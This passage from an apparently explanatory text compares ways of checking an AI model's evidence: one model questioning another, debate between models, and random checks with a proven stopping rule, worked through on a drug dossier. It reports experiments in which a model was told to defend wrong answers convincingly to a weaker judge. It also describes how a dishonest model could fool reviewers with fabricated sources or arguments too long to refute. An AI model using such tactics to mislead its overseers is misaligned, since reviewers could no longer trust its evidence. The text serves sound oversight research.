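*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports newer simulations of one model questioning another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones without changes. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right.

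Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. These two models came from different companies and were also more capable, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the graduate-level questions. Haiku, the judge, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could be due to chance.

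### When both sides can cite manufactured sources

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the story determined the right answer, so a quotation verified against it was good evidence. They acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right. Matching a dossier's quotations to their sources doesn't solve this problem, because the sources themselves may be fabricated.

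One model might quote a fabricated trial to show that the migraine drug works, and its opponent might quote a fabricated retraction notice to show that the trial is unreliable. Both quotations match their sources, so a judge who reads only the transcript has no good way to choose between them. A dishonest opponent can also use a fabricated retraction notice to discredit a genuine trial.

Debate can still help the committee decide what to check. An opponent trying to win has a reason to point out that the trial has no registry entry or that the named hospital has no record of it. The committee can then check the registry or call the hospital itself, and it should give no credit for an objection until it has done so.

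Debate works only if the opponent can find something wrong. If no record contradicts a fabricated trial, both debaters may believe it and argue about something else.

### Arguments too long to refute

Debate can also fail when all the sources are genuine. Suppose the author model argues that the new drug will save the hospital money, using a calculation with 100 assumptions about prices, dosage, staff time and missed appointments. The opponent's own estimate shows a loss, so it concludes that the first calculation must contain a mistake. But each assumption looks reasonable, and the opponent can't find the bad one.

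Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post. The opponent can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound calculation, so the judge can't tell from the objection whether the calculation is sound. Asking the author model to defend one step at a time doesn't help much if the judge doesn't know which step to ask about.

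Small doubts also add up over a long argument. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who rejected every argument this long would also reject the sound ones.

The committee can ask for a shorter argument or a second way to reach the conclusion. For example, it could compare the drug's predicted cost with the actual spending of a hospital that already uses it. If the figures differ greatly, the committee has reason to distrust the calculation even if nobody can find the mistake. If no shorter argument or outside comparison is available, it should treat the saving as unproven.

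### Questioning as an interactive proof

In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test claims by a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The verifier chooses questions so that a false claim has a known chance of being detected, however cleverly the prover replies. Zhang and colleagues adapt this idea to a human verifier who questions an AI and sometimes makes mistakes.

One example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the list has J requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of finding a failure.

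Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so the chance that it passes is at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to everything so far.

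Suppose the committee tests whether all 40 claims in the migraine dossier match their sources, and carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If only one claim is wrong, r = 1 − 0.9/40 = 0.9775. If the committee picks claims at random, it needs 132 passed checks to keep the chance of wrongly accepting the dossier below 5%. Checking every claim twice would take 80 checks and would miss the bad claim 1% of the time, if the second reading is as likely to catch it as the first. Random draws need more checks because they repeat some claims and skip others.

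The rule can also reject sound dossiers, because one mistake by the reader may be enough to fail a check. If the model always supplies adequate evidence, the theorem guarantees only a 0.9¹³² chance, or about one in a million, that a sound dossier passes all 132 checks. The real chance may be higher, since not every mistake leads to a rejection.

The method works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing the fault. Suppose half of the patients in the trial's spreadsheet are imaginary, and an auditor with access to hospital records checks rows at random. Each row has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud, so five accurate checks would miss it about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics, in which five quick random tests meet error limits that one full calculation does not, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in the longer task.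 They assume the human error rates rather than measuring them.

The committee can also follow up suspicious answers, as long as it reserves a fixed share of its checks for random draws. If it relies only on the random draws to catch a false claim, reserving half of its checks for them roughly doubles the total number of checks it needs.

The guarantee requires the claim and the records to stay fixed during the review. The committee also needs a justified value for q, and c must hold even when the model words its replies to confuse the reader, so an average success rate isn't enough. Recchia and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that c is high when readers know which answer the model favours. Zhang and colleagues did not test their rule on people, and the models in their simulations did not follow the rule.

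They also point out that checking whether a source supports a claim does not test whether the source is correct. If the dossier accurately cites a fabricated trial, a support check always passes, so q and r are both 1. Each pass then multiplies the evidence score by 1, so the committee learns nothing about whether the trial is genuine.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
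|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the author model | Contradictions and careless mistakes | Evidence the model withholds, and consistent falsehoods | The judge's time, and a risk of growing more confident in a wrong answer |
| Debate | Omissions and weak steps that an opponent can point out | Fakes that no record contradicts, and mistakes neither side can find | A capable opponent with its own search tools, and outside checks of both sides' evidence |
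| Random checks with a fixed stopping rule | Any fault the check can expose, with a known probability | Faults outside the list, and false sources that the check accepts | Often more than a hundred checks, and some sound dossiers rejected |

For the migraine dossier, debate makes most sense on the four decisive claims, because the committee has time to verify each objection to them. Random checks suit long sets of records, such as patient files, in which a serious fraud would affect many entries. Questioning the author model takes the least effort of the three and can save time, for example by finding the page that supports a claim.
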